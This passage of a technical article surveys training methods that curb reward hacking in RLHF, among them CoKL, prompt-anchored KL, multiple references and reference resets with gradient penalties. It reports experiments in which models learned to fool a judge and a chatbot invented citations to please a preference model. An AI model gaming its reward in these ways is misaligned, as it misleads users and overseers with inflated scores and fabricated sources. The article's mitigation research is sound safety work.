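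| Penalty | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Imitating the reference's correct answers | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

CoKL had the best average at every size, but its lead over imitating the reference's correct answers was small. Most of the benefit came from training on samples from the reference, which reverse KL does not do. CoKL has to collect these samples before training starts, and it can't protect skills on prompts where the reference never produced a correct answer.

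These results show skill retention, not protection against reward exploitation. A reward model scored the chat replies, so a policy that exploited it could also have scored well. CoKL also relies on the check being correct. In Moya and colleagues' example, the reference produces one hack for every 50 correct answers and the check accepts both, so CoKL would preserve that ratio.

### Anchoring how the model reads the prompt

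*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) penalizes the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions on the prompt, with no penalty on the response. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those in the prompt, but ordinary training ignores the predictions made there.

In three tasks with exploitable rewards, the penalty kept the rate of exploitation below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the real task was the same or better, with no change to the reward or the environment.

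The penalty doesn't constrain the policy π(y|x) directly. If a table stored a separate probability for every response, training would reach the same policy as it does without an anchor, which would be the exploit if the exploit has the highest reward. The method can work only because a neural network uses the same parameters to process the prompt and to write the response. Constraining how the network processes the prompt changes which solutions training finds easily, so the formulas for the regularized equilibrium don't apply.

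Two further experiments support this explanation. Altering the model's internal activations on the prompt gave better combinations of low exploitation and high accuracy than altering them on the response. Copying prompt activations from one model to another could raise or lower exploitation in the receiving model. This suggests that a model learns to exploit a reward partly by changing how it represents the task.

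The method relies on the reference's understanding of what the prompt asks for, which an ordinary anchor mixes with everything else. This helps when the reference understands the task but performs it badly, because the policy is free to improve its answers. It does not protect against the reference's existing misunderstandings. It may also fail if a policy can exploit the reward without changing how it interprets the task, and three tasks are too few to show how often that happens.

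### More than one reference

Anchoring to several models can weaken a flaw that only one of them has. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to one. The best policy is the one-learner formula with a single combined reference:

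π_ref(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ · …

This is a weighted geometric mean, in which a low probability counts heavily. Suppose the weights are equal, and one reference gives a certain bad reply 10% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. The combined reference gives it 0.33% of the time. With forward KL, the combined reference would be the ordinary average, which gives it about 5% of the time.

The same calculation applies to a good reply that only one model is likely to give, and with reverse KL, any reference that gives a reply zero probability rules it out. The method therefore treats disagreement between references as evidence of a flaw. That is reasonable if the models have different quirks but share their strengths. Models trained on similar text may also share flaws, and if both references give the bad reply 10% of the time, so does the combination. Every reference must also score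 every sampled response, which adds computation to training. The paper's results are theoretical, so they don't show how often real models' flaws differ.

### Resetting the reference when the reward is learned

In zero-sum games with known payoffs, repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest policy leads to a Nash equilibrium. With a learned reward, the policy may instead approach a reply that the reward model wrongly scores highest. For a single learner, each round multiplies the odds between any two given replies by the same factor, so the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty strength of β/i instead of β.

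Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets worked better in practice than a weaker penalty, although by that calculation they should be no better. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a gold reward model. The table shows how often the models' summaries beat reference summaries.

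| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, lowering β with a fixed reference did not match reference resets at any strength tested. The paper attributes the difference to how training settles within each round. After the reward levels off, the gradient keeps shrinking and the policy moves to a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's outputs there.

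The theory explains this by assuming that similar responses have similar true rewards. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, so a policy on a sharp peak of the reward is probably exploiting an error. The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, a setting quite different from text generation.

Ackermann and colleagues then penalized the size of the gradient directly, with no reference model. On a set of everyday instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a fixed KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no penalty. In mathematics with a small language model as the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Training with the KL penalty instead raised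 accuracy to 55.5%, and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%. The gradient penalty increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

Smoothness provides information about the reward's errors that an anchor doesn't use. But relying on smoothness can still miss an exploit that works over a wide range of similar responses, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could even favour one. The chatbot's invented sources might be an exploit of this kind. If the preference model gives a high score to anything that resembles a citation, changing the citation's details won't lower the score.

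A reset also makes an exploit harder to remove. In the chatbot example at β = 0.1, three rounds of training with resets bring the share of answers with sources to 80%. Suppose the developers discover that the sources are invented and correct the preference model so that it prefers the plain answer 70% of the time. If the reference is the latest policy, 36% of answers still include sources after the next round, because the penalty now discourages dropping them. With the original reference, the share would fall to 0.1%. Developers can reduce this risk by having people check a sample of the policy's answers before each reset and by keeping earlier references to go back to if needed.
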